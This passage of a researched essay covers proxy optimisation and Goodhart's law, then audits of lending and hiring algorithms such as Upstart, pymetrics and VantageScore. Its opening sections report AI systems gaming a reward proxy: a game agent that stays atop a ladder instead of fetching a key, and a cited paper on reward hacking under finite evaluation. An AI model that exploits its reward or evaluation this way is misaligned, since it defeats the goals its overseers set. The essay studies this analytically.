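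Now suppose the designers, knowing that courses lead to jobs, award 5 points for each week a client spends on a course. Under this proxy, moving people on earns about 1.03 points a week, while keeping one client on the course for ever earns 5. A system that maximises the proxy will therefore keep the client there, which loses 1 point a week on the true objective, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even a slight confusion of means and ends can make things worse, if the final reward is large and rare enough. The danger arises when a valuable outcome can't recur often, but a step towards it that has no value in itself can be repeated often. Their theorem covers only the three-state case, but they point to a game-playing agent that climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching a key.

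*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, compares a very capable optimiser of a fixed proxy with a system that has no information about its surroundings. Under the paper's assumptions, the uninformed system does better unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A robot with random controls, for example, just falls over, which does little harm. The main proof makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, though the paper extends the proof to groups of similar outcomes. The paper also proves a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law", which shows that optimising even a proxy with little information can be better than having no information, if the proxy is optimised only to a limited degree.

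### How hard does an institution push?

Most of these results assume an optimiser that keeps acting on the world. A credit scorecard, which adds up points for an applicant's characteristics, doesn't do this. An analyst fits it once to past loans and stops when it predicts them about as well as it can. In use, it produces scores without taking further steps to raise x. Marklund and colleagues note that systems with frozen parameters aren't explicitly optimising an objective while in use, but leave open when such systems are safe. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, praised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's formalisation but doubts that utility maximisation is a good default model of AI systems in general.

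Other assumptions of the theorem also fit a static scorecard poorly. The theorem assumes that the proxy reaches its highest possible value, but a formula with a dozen inputs can be adjusted only a little. It also assumes that the attributes compete for resources, but there may be slack, as when Zanger-Tishler and colleagues dropped inputs from the hospital model and did better on both need and equality. Legal duties can also raise the minimum level of an attribute. If the lender had to keep one employee on appeals, the process would stop at (9, 1), worth 4.00.

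If a scorecard ignores fair treatment, fairness could end up high or low, depending on how it relates to the label. So the theory helps explain an initial gap, but gives little reason to expect an unchanged scorecard to get steadily worse.

A lender's model can become less accurate when borrowers manipulate their data. Gamba and Hennessy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, consider a lender that fits a model to borrowers who had no reason to manipulate their data, then uses it on borrowers who do. Suppose the true chance of repayment is 0.50 + 0.05z, where z is some financial ratio, and every new borrower makes z look 2 points higher. The model then overstates everyone's chance of repayment by 0.10. The lender can correct this by lowering the constant to 0.40. But if only some borrowers inflate their figures, the lender can't tell which ones, and the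 ratio becomes less informative. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, propose judging each candidate model on the data that people would submit if the lender used it.

Repeated tuning optimises a proxy more strongly than a single fit does. If a bank refits its model every month, tries hundreds of variants and keeps the one with the highest predicted profit, it repeatedly moves towards the proxy's maximum. But the gains may soon run out if every variant uses the same inputs and label.

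The firm using a model can optimise the stand-in much harder than the model can, because it can change much more, including where it advertises, which data it buys and how many people handle appeals. Gamba and Hennesy cite a 2010 paper by Rajan, Seru and Vig on lenders' incentives. As lenders sell more of their loans to investors, they have less reason to gather information that doesn't fit in a database, and default estimates from earlier years turn out too low.

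Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 model of employee incentives by the economists Holmström and Milgrom to this kind of partial pressure. An agent with limited effort responds partly to its evaluation, with weight λ, and partly to the real goal, with weight 1 − λ. They prove that the agent tends to neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out. If λ is 0.5 and the evaluation gives accuracy its true weight, the lender's staff will in effect maximise √x + 0.5√y. They settle at (8, 2), worth 4.24. At λ = 0.9 they settle near (9.9, 0.1), worth about 3.46. In this model, the gap stays constant as long as λ does. A lender that tied more of its managers' pay to accuracy would widen the gap, even if the algorithm didn't change.

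### Correcting the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest, as one remedy, holding constant every attribute left out of the proxy, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The lender would then stop at (8, 2). They concede that this is difficult when there are many such attributes and some are unknown.

Their other remedy is periodic correction. At regular intervals, the institution checks the whole state and either switches the system off or gives it a new proxy, made of the attributes that would currently add the most value for the resources they use. At (8, 2), the new proxy would be y. If the system then moves one employee a month from x to y, true value rises to 4.38, then 4.45, then 4.47 at (5, 5), where the lender should stop it. If nobody checks for eight months, the system continues to (0, 10) and true value falls to 3.16, the same as if it had pursued only accuracy.

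Improvement is guaranteed only if changes are slow relative to the checks. The system must also be efficient, meaning that it gives up one attribute only when this gains another that the proxy counts. Without efficiency, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. In theory, combining both remedies, with a proxy made of the most and least valuable attributes at each check, leads to the best possible state.

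The hardest requirement for a real lender to meet is probably observing the whole state. In the model, whoever sets the proxy can observe every attribute, including those the proxy omits. A lender that receives monthly figures on accuracy but none on how it treats applicants could revise its lending model every month and still end up at (10, 0).

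## What have audits of lending algorithms found?

Lenders usually say that they want to measure risk accurately, widen access to credit and treat applicants equally. Upstart, for example, says on its *Fair lending* page that its purpose is to improve access to credit, that its models assess people's ability to repay more accurately, and that it tests every application for fairness. Banks and credit unions use Upstart's models to make consumer loans through its US platform.

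Equal treatment in lending can mean at least two things. It can mean that the model ignores race and sex, which US law forbids lenders to use in most credit decisions. It can also mean that people who pose the same risk pay the same price. The most detailed audit of a lending algorithm so far suggests that ignoring race and sex can lead a lender to charge different prices for the same risk.

### A test based on profit

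Outside researchers seldom see the data a lender uses, so they often have to compare approval rates or interest rates without knowing how risky each applicant looked. But Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, had records of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, provided by a large US online lending platform they don't name. The records included every variable in the platform's risk model and each borrower's monthly repayments. Software made all the approval and pricing decisions.

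Black borrowers paid an average annual rate of 20.2 percent and White borrowers 19.4 percent. Black borrowers also defaulted more often, so their higher rate might have been too high, too low or about right for the extra risk.

Coots and colleagues used a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender matches each interest rate to the borrower's risk, its loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. If one group's loans earn more, that group has probably paid too much for its risk. The researchers measured profit as the internal rate of return, the lender's yearly return after accounting for the size and timing of all repayments and losses.

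| Borrowers | Average annual rate charged | Share who defaulted | Lender's yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

Men defaulted more often than women but paid almost the same interest rate, so men's loans were cheap relative to their risk and women's were expensive. Black borrowers' loans were also cheap relative to their risk.

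Comparing default rates alone would have been misleading. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10 percent. If most approved borrowers in one group have a 3 percent risk and most in another have an 8 percent risk, the groups will default at different rates even though the lender applied the same rule to both. The profit test largely avoids this problem because the interest rate should reflect each borrower's risk.

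Lower risk does not explain the lower profits from Black borrowers and men. Cautious lenders accept lower returns on safer loans, but these borrowers were among the riskier groups, and the platform had set some of its highest profit targets for them. Coots and colleagues also tested whether the gaps arose because Black borrowers and men shop around more and accept only good offers. Using 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, they estimated the returns if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and found the same gaps.

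That left errors in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on its variables, again without race or sex. Their model was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, meaning that its predicted default rates matched the actual ones. It clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. The researchers' model might have faults that the platform's lacks, but the platform's actual interest rates showed a similar pattern. Among borrowers paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

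### How leaving out race can misprice a loan

Suppose 1,000 borrowers have identical credit files. Of the 900 White borrowers, 90 (10 percent) will default, and of the 100 Black borrowers, 14 (14 percent) will. A model that can't use race predicts the average risk, 10.4 percent, for everyone. It overestimates the White borrowers' risk by 0.4 percentage points and underestimates the Black borrowers' risk by 3.6 points. The error is smaller for White borrowers because they make up most of the group, so the average is close to their default rate.

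If the loans last a year, defaulters repay nothing, and the lender wants to earn 8 percent overall, the lender has to charge everyone about 20.5 percent. It then earns about 8.5 percent on the White borrowers and 3.7 percent on the Black borrowers. The real gap was much smaller, but returns were still lower on the Black borrowers.

Something other than race itself could cause the difference in defaults. Coots and colleagues suggest, as one possibility among many, that people with the same income differ in whether friends and family can help them through a difficult period. Credit files don't record whether borrowers have such help.

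When the researchers added estimates of race and sex to their model, it became well calibrated for every group. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that watched only AUC would hardly have noticed the problem. Switching models would have cut approvals of Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raised approvals of women by about 1.5. Average rates would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men. Using the new model would also have been illegal, because the law bars lenders from using race and sex in this way. The platform might be able to close the gap with a lawful variable, but nobody knows which variable would work.

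The direction of the error may be surprising after the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. The two errors are actually similar. The hospital's software underestimated how much care Black patients needed, and the lending model underestimated how likely Black borrowers were to default. A low score keeps a patient out of a care programme but gets a borrower a cheaper loan. (The loan may not be much of a favour to a borrower who then defaults.)

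The profit test can't detect every kind of discrimination. A lender that refused half its Black applicants at random and priced the other half's loans correctly would pass. Coots and colleagues also had to estimate each borrower's race and sex, because the law generally bars lenders from collecting this information for loans other than mortgages. They think such estimates may understate racial gaps.

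### Two kinds of error in one credit score

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) studied VantageScore 4.0, a widely used credit score. They linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people, so they didn't have to guess anyone's race. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years, compared with 47 percent of White people and 39 percent of Asian people. Similarly, 54 percent of people from the poorest fifth of families fell behind, compared with 43 percent of those from the richest fifth.

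So the pattern at the fintech platform is probably not limited to one company. The company behind VantageScore had found no racial bias of this kind, but it had used ZIP codes to estimate race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced its result and found that using ZIP codes was the main reason it differed from theirs.

The same score is also wrong in the opposite direction. Among people who had never missed a payment and didn't go on to miss one, Black 25-year-olds had scores more than 30 points lower on average than White 25-year-olds, according to *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article about this research.

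A perfectly calibrated score can still rate reliable borrowers in one group as riskier than reliable borrowers in another. Suppose a score puts everyone at either 10 or 30 percent risk, and both figures are correct for both groups. Group A has 80 people at 10 percent and 20 at 30 percent, while group B has 50 at each. In group A, 86 people will repay, and their average predicted risk is 13.3 percent. In group B, 80 will repay, and their average is 18.8 percent. Reliable borrowers in group B look riskier because more of them have files that resemble those of people who default.

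Horwich cites a result by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg that no risk score can remove both kinds of error when groups default at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly. An auditor who checks whether people with the same score default at the same rate in each group may therefore find that the score favours Black borrowers, while one who checks how it treats people who always pay may find that it penalises the Black borrowers among them. A lender that promises "equal treatment" could mean either standard.

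### When the records say less about some people

A credit score can be right on average for a group and still be poor at predicting which of its members will default. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this using credit records for 50 million people, linked to property records and demographic data. They tested how well an earlier version of VantageScore predicted default among mortgage applicants. They partly solved the selective labels problem by using other debts, such as car loans, to see which of the applicants refused by lenders later defaulted.

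The credit score's AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy, was about 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and about 9 percent lower for low-income applicants. Blattner and Nelson then tested whether the model or the data caused the gap. If the gap arose because a single model fitted the majority best, training a separate model for each group should have narrowed it. Separate models made little difference, even with machine learning and hundreds of variables, and nor did giving the disadvantaged groups more weight in training. About half the gap came from differences in applicants' credit files, such as the number and kinds of loans they had held and for how many years.

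Adding race to a model is therefore unlikely to solve this problem. It can correct an estimate that is too low for a whole group, as Coots and colleagues found, but it can't do much to distinguish between two people in that group whose files are nearly empty.

This lack of information can lead lenders to refuse good borrowers. Suppose a lender approves applicants with an estimated risk below 10 percent, and the average applicant's risk is 14 percent. From one applicant's file alone, the lender would estimate a risk of 6 percent. If the file is detailed, the lender might give it a weight of 80 percent and the average a weight of 20 percent, for an estimate of 7.6 percent, and approve the loan. If the file is thin, the lender might give it a weight of only 40 percent, for an estimate of 10.8 percent, and refuse. In both cases, the lender has made sensible use of what it knows.

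Blattner and Nelson also built a model of the mortgage market to estimate the effect of more precise credit scores. They calculated that the random error in the scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making the scores equally precise would shrink the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional minority applicants approved would be people whom lenders had been wrong to refuse even on economic grounds. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including bell-shaped distributions of risk, and the model leaves out how lenders set interest rates.

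Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about better modelling. Their machine learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, which they attribute to the model performing better with low-quality data. Both results could be right, because a better model could predict more accurately from a thin credit file than existing scores do, but still less accurately than it would from a full one.

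Thin credit files can also stay thin, because someone whom lenders refuse will have fewer repayments on record later, which makes another refusal more likely. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis". It could make an initial gap persist for years, though it doesn't necessarily make the gap grow.

### The Upstart monitorship

Outsiders can sometimes negotiate access to a lender's model. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders using education data, including Upstart, might disadvantage people who had attended minority-serving colleges. It concluded that these applicants paid more than otherwise similar people. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor and publish the results. The arrangement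 ended with the last of four reports, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), without agreement on a central question.

The monitor checked whether any variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, meaning that it helped the model solely or largely because it was correlated with one of them. The monitor found no good evidence of this. Some variables predicted whether an applicant was 62 or older, but that didn't seem to be the main reason they were useful. However, the monitor tested variables one at a time, and a machine learning model can combine several harmless-looking variables into a close proxy for race.

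The monitor found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but no gap exceeded its threshold of 0.30 standard deviations. The approval rate for Black applicants, however, was less than 90 percent of the rate for White applicants, which failed the monitor's test, a stricter version of the four-fifths rule. Upstart called such disparities "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

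The monitor deliberately did not adjust these approval rates for creditworthiness, because it reasoned that an ordinary credit criterion can itself cause a disparity and that another criterion might work as well while causing a smaller disparity. Coots and colleagues asked a different question, since a model could approve Black applicants at a lower rate than White applicants and still underestimate the risk of the Black applicants it approves.

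The monitor then looked for a less discriminatory alternative by training many versions of the model with different variables and settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes two of these versions in detail.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (points on Upstart's scale) | +4.8 | +15.3 |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
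| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of the banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either version would have brought it more fees. But its partners would have expected to earn less, and Upstart depends on their money.

Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how much accuracy Upstart should give up for a fairer model. The monitor observed that a model's error can't be known exactly because it varies with the test data. It estimated that the average error of Upstart's existing model was uncertain by about 10 points either way, and proposed accepting any fairer model whose average error fell within that range. Model 2 qualified, but Model 4 did not. Upstart preferred to compare two models directly on the same data.

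The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose the existing model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five batches of loans, and a fairer model has errors of 485, 495, 505, 515 and 525. The existing model's average error is 500, with an uncertainty of about 7 points. The fairer model's average is 505, which is within that uncertainty, so it passes the monitor's test. But it would fail Upstart's comparison because its error is 5 points higher on every batch.

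Upstart's method is better for identifying the more accurate model, but it doesn't show whether the difference in accuracy matters. The monitor had some evidence that the difference might not matter. In one experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the period used for training, but only 0.4 points worse on those from the following quarter. Some information from the later loans had leaked into the design of the fairer model, so this test is weaker than it looks. Model 2 was also about as good as Upstart's model at predicting default alone, without the risk that borrowers repay early.

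Oddly, the loss that the monitor's method permits depends on how much testing the lender does. With the larger number of test batches that Upstart normally used, the range would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would have passed only narrowly. The expected loss of profit seems a more sensible basis for the decision, though the profit figures assume that Upstart's existing predictions were correct. The monitor found signs that the model overestimated defaults, so some of the people it refused might have been profitable customers.

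The parties also disagreed about how much accuracy to give up for wider access, so no test could have completely settled the matter. Relman Colfax warned that a lender that requires a fairer model to be as accurate as its current one will rarely if ever adopt one, and that its testing then risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart replied that the monitor's standard would reduce its model's accuracy unacceptably.

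Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished testing Model 2, so the monitor recommended using its method on future models instead. Upstart rejected this recommendation but adopted nearly all the others, including the 0.90 threshold. According to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, Upstart proposed its own approach and said it could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor did not check this claim.

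Upstart says it still searches for less discriminatory models and shares the results with its lending partners. The federal basis for requiring such searches is in dispute. The National Fair Housing Alliance's lawsuit, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), challenges the CFPB rule that removed disparate impact from its credit regulation. Meanwhile, the company has been growing. Upstart (2026) announced in July that a federal bank regulator had conditionally approved its plan to open a national bank, and said that more than 90 percent of loans on its platform involve no human intervention by Upstart.

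### The allegations against Earnest

State investigators can demand documents that researchers never see. On July 10, 2025, Massachusetts announced a settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans (Orrick, *Massachusetts attorney general settles with student lender for $2.5M*, 2025). The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* lists the allegations and the terms. Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting any of them, so no court has tested the following account.

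Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model gave each applicant a subscore based on their college's cohort default rate, the average rate at which its former students default on their loans. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest's staff had chosen variables and weights for the model that they expected to predict default. The document includes no figures for the disparity and no information on how well the variable predicted whether an individual would repay.

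Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who didn't have at least a green card. It applied this rule before its model assessed anyone, without considering whether applicants could repay. The attorney general said this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Implementing the rule perfectly or using better data would not have changed its effect.

Much of the complaint concerned Earnest's human underwriters. Until 2018, they could overrule the model on approvals and interest rates, although written policy required a senior officer or a committee to approve exceptions. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. According to the attorney general, some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results.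 Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce the earlier refinancing decisions, which would have carried the underwriters' inconsistent judgements into it.

Earnest also had a fair lending policy, which required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new underwriting criterion complied. The attorney general alleged that no employee ever did so and that the company never tested its models for disparate impact. If that's true, Earnest had a written commitment to fair lending and a procedure for upholding it, but its staff ignored the procedure.

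Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to test its underwriting models every year and again after events such as a model update. It must also record when each model was in use, what the model predicted for each applicant and whether borrowers repaid.

### Intent and change over time

The investigators had internal messages in which underwriters discussed their own biases. Even so, the attorney general alleged only that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its practices were unfair, which covers carelessness as well as intent. Statistics are even weaker evidence of motive. Coots and colleagues stress that the developers of a miscalibrated model were not necessarily negligent.

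These audits also contain little evidence about drift. Upstart says its model becomes fairer over time because it lends to people whom traditional lenders would have refused, and their repayments help the model recognise similar applicants. This is plausible, since those repayments would fill in some of the missing records. But the monitorship can't confirm it. Shortly before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and adjusted its data so that minority-serving colleges were, on average, equal to others. Relman Colfax did not test the effect of these changes, so its reports don't measure the original gap.

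The later measurements don't show a clear improvement. In early 2021, Hispanic applicants had a higher approval rate than White applicants, and the ratio of Black to White approval rates was below the 0.90 threshold. A year later, Upstart's own figures showed that the ratio for Black applicants was still below the threshold and that Hispanic applicants had a slightly lower approval rate than White applicants. Upstart had changed its model in the meantime, its applicants may have changed too, and the monitor did not repeat its full analysis on the later data.

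A change in interest rates on the platform that Coots and colleagues studied is similarly hard to explain. Black borrowers' rates were on average 0.8 percentage points higher than White borrowers' in 2019, and 1.4 points higher among people who accepted loans between 2021 and 2023. The platform may have started to overcharge Black borrowers, corrected some of its earlier underestimate of their risk, or attracted a different mix of applicants. The researchers had no repayment records for the later loans, so they could not repeat the profit test on them.

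## What have audits of hiring algorithms found?

Lenders eventually learn which borrowers repaid, but employers have no comparable record of merit, even for the people they hire. This makes it hard to run anything like the profit test on a hiring tool, so audits of hiring reveal more about equality between groups than about merit.

### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

In 2014, Amazon began building software to pick out the best job applicants from their résumés. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on the accounts of five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and places, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés sent to the company over ten years. The software rated each applicant from one to five stars.

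By 2015, Amazon had realised that the models' ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but its staff couldn't be sure the models wouldn't discriminate based on others. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

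Dastin's explanation for the bias, that most of the old résumés came from men, is incomplete. If 900 men and 100 women applied and the company hired 10 percent of each, the word "women's" would be equally common among successful and unsuccessful applicants, so a model that predicted who got hired would learn nothing from it. For the word to count against someone, the company must have hired women at a lower rate than men with similar résumés, or the model must have favoured résumés that resembled past ones, which would penalise anything unusual. Dastin doesn't say what outcome the models predicted.

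The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and the sources said Amazon closed the project because the results were almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case shows how an algorithm can depart from its institution's values during development, but there is no evidence that anyone was denied a job because of it.

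### Games in place of résumés

The hiring software company pymetrics scores applicants using 12 or 16 short online games rather than résumés. It uses the games to measure traits such as trust, planning and willingness to take risks. Its models don't receive applicants' names, sex or race.

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. At least half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but couldn't veto their findings.

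For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 players who already do the job for that employer from random players in its database. The model then gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and applicants who score below 0.5 are labeled "do not recommend". On average, 41.8 percent of applications received this label. Bommasani and colleagues did not have the employers' final decisions. They treat the label as a rejection because employers receive about 2,400 applications per position and are unlikely to look further at those with the label.

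The model therefore uses resemblance to current staff as a stand-in for merit. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that these staff are supposed to be the employer's high performers, whom pymetrics identifies with the client's help. But the model compares them with outsiders, not with colleagues who do the same job badly. Suppose a bank has mostly recruited its traders from well-off families, and that people from such families take more risks in the games than the average player. Suppose also that risk-taking in the games is unrelated to trading ability. The bank's best traders will still take more risks than the outsiders, so the model will count risk-taking in an applicant's favour. The bank's old recruiting habits can thus influence the model even though nobody trained it on hiring decisions.

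### An average that passes and positions that fail

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of applications from White applicants, 56.8 percent from Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent from Asian applicants and 52.5 percent from Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 0.90 times the rate for White applicants, an impact ratio above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. Bommasani and colleagues also averaged the impact ratios across positions, and the result was lower but still above 0.8 for every group. The company's own researchers had earlier reported aggregate results that also met the threshold.

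However, US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, because employers fill jobs separately. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested every position for which at least 30 applicants reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
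| Average impact ratio across positions | 0.839 | 0.870 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations there at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

About a tenth of the positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, but those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications, or about 490 each, more than twice the average. Part of the difference comes from the test for adverse impact, because a low ratio at a position with few applicants is seldom statistically significant and so doesn't count.

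Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for the university, explains the contrast with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Averaging the two makes the tool look fair. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that they found roughly this pattern. But only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants, so large gaps in opposite directions can't have been common.

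More likely, combining the results hid large gaps at a few positions among small gaps at many others. Suppose ten jobs each attract 100 Black and 100 White applicants. At nine of them, the tool recommends 55 Black and 60 White applicants, for a ratio of 0.92. At the tenth, it recommends 30 Black and 60 White applicants, for a ratio of 0.50. Across all ten jobs, it recommends 525 of 1,000 Black and 600 of 1,000 White applicants, for a seemingly acceptable ratio of 0.88.

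Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some gaps by chance. The researchers allowed for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 percent. The correction reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82, and chance can't account for most of those 82.

Missing data are a bigger problem, because about 60 percent of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm, since they could not count these people or test positions where too few applicants reported their race. This seems right for the totals, but the ratios could be too high or too low if people who disclose their race score differently from those who don't. Only 16 percent of applicants said they lived in the United States, and over half gave no country.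 US law may not cover some of the flagged positions, though the disparity would be the same.

The models treated men and women much more equally. Only 17 positions, or 1.75 percent of those tested, had adverse impact on women. When the researchers grouped applicants by both race and sex, 44 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. That figure is not directly comparable with the 26 percent for all Black applicants, because each group is compared with the group that has the highest selection rate, and that rate tends to rise when people are divided into more groups.

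### How tested models could still fail

Pymetrics had required every model to meet the four-fifths rule and had built a test for it, so a failure to specify values cannot explain these disparities. Wilson and colleagues examined that test in the summer of 2020. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the other four authors' university, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings.

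The test uses a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who have reported their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. A model must achieve an impact ratio of at least 0.8 among these players at two cut-offs, or pymetrics won't release it. A second data scientist also had to review each model and a checklist of more than 100 questions. The auditors read the source code and tried to defeat the test by supplying manipulated data on a client's employees, but they never got a biased model through. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

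Both studies can be right, because they measured different people. Suppose a model recommends 55 percent of White players and 50 percent of Black players in the bias group, a ratio of 0.91. A consulting firm then uses the model, and the firm's White applicants happen to resemble its staff unusually closely. If the model recommends 70 percent of them and 52 percent of the Black applicants, the ratio is 0.74, even though the model hasn't changed and the test was accurate for the bias group.

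Wilson and colleagues had warned that they could not check whether the bias group resembled the applicants for any particular job, and that it included only past players who had volunteered their race and sex. They took reassurance from the company's statement that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but their audit did not cover this retesting. The new findings suggest that the retesting missed many failures or caught them too late for thousands of applicants.

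Pymetrics may also have tested each model on the combined applicants for all its positions, in which case a model could pass overall but fail for one position. The data contain 555 models and 1,746 positions, or about three positions per model. Some clients also had their own versions of the checks, and one project the auditors sampled came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the adverse impact test. Bommasani and colleagues did not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they can't say which of these explanations is correct.

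Bana told Smith that the study has "no causal evidence", but offered two guesses. One was that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, a balloon-popping game measures risk tolerance, and someone close to poverty may have good reason to be more cautious. The other was that the employers' current staff, whom the models are trained to recognise, were not very diverse.

The study also doesn't show whether the disparities existed from the start or developed through drift. Its main figures combine all the applications a position received, so a flagged position might have shown a disparity from its first week or only after its applicants changed. Stanford HAI overstates the findings when it says that hiring tools "increase racial bias", because the researchers had no record of whom these employers would have chosen without the software.

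No one can tell from these data how far the recommendations depart from merit. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and Wilson and colleagues agreed beforehand not to examine whether the games predict performance. Wilson and colleagues saw a confidential presentation of the company's own validation results and urged the company to publish them. If the games don't predict performance, the tool neither selects on merit nor treats groups equally. If they do, the employers could argue that the disparities are a business necessity, though they might still have to consider a less discriminatory alternative.

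### Being rejected everywhere

When many employers use one vendor, similar models may screen the same person repeatedly. Applicants can play the pymetrics games only once every 330 days, and the company reuses their results for each new application. If someone misunderstood the instructions for one game, the mistake would therefore affect all their applications through pymetrics for most of a year.

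Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation from any of them. To judge whether this is a lot, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often it would happen if the decisions were statistically independent. If position j recommends a share sⱼ of its applicants, the chance that four positions all reject someone is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

If four positions each reject the average share of applicants, 41.8 percent, and decide independently, the chance that a person is rejected from all four is 0.418⁴, or about 3 percent. The researchers did this calculation with the actual rejection rates for the positions each person had applied to. They found that more people were rejected everywhere than the calculation predicted, regardless of how many applications people made.

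The paper's abstract instead highlights that 4 percent of people who made ten applications were rejected every time. This is far more than would be expected if rejections were independent, but only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4 percent is about 21 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people.

The baseline in effect treats one person's four applications as if they came from four unrelated people. Any lasting difference between applicants, such as ability, will therefore push the observed figure above the baseline. Four human interviewers working independently would also tend to reject the same unqualified candidate. So the excess doesn't by itself show that anyone was rejected wrongly, or that sharing a vendor caused it.

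Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this by analysing an experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Some of those companies probably used algorithms, but they are unlikely to have all used the same vendor. Applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if the companies decided independently. Of 318 fictitious applicants who applied to four jobs, 28.9 percent heard back from none, compared with an expected 33.3 percent. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be a feature of centralised screening.

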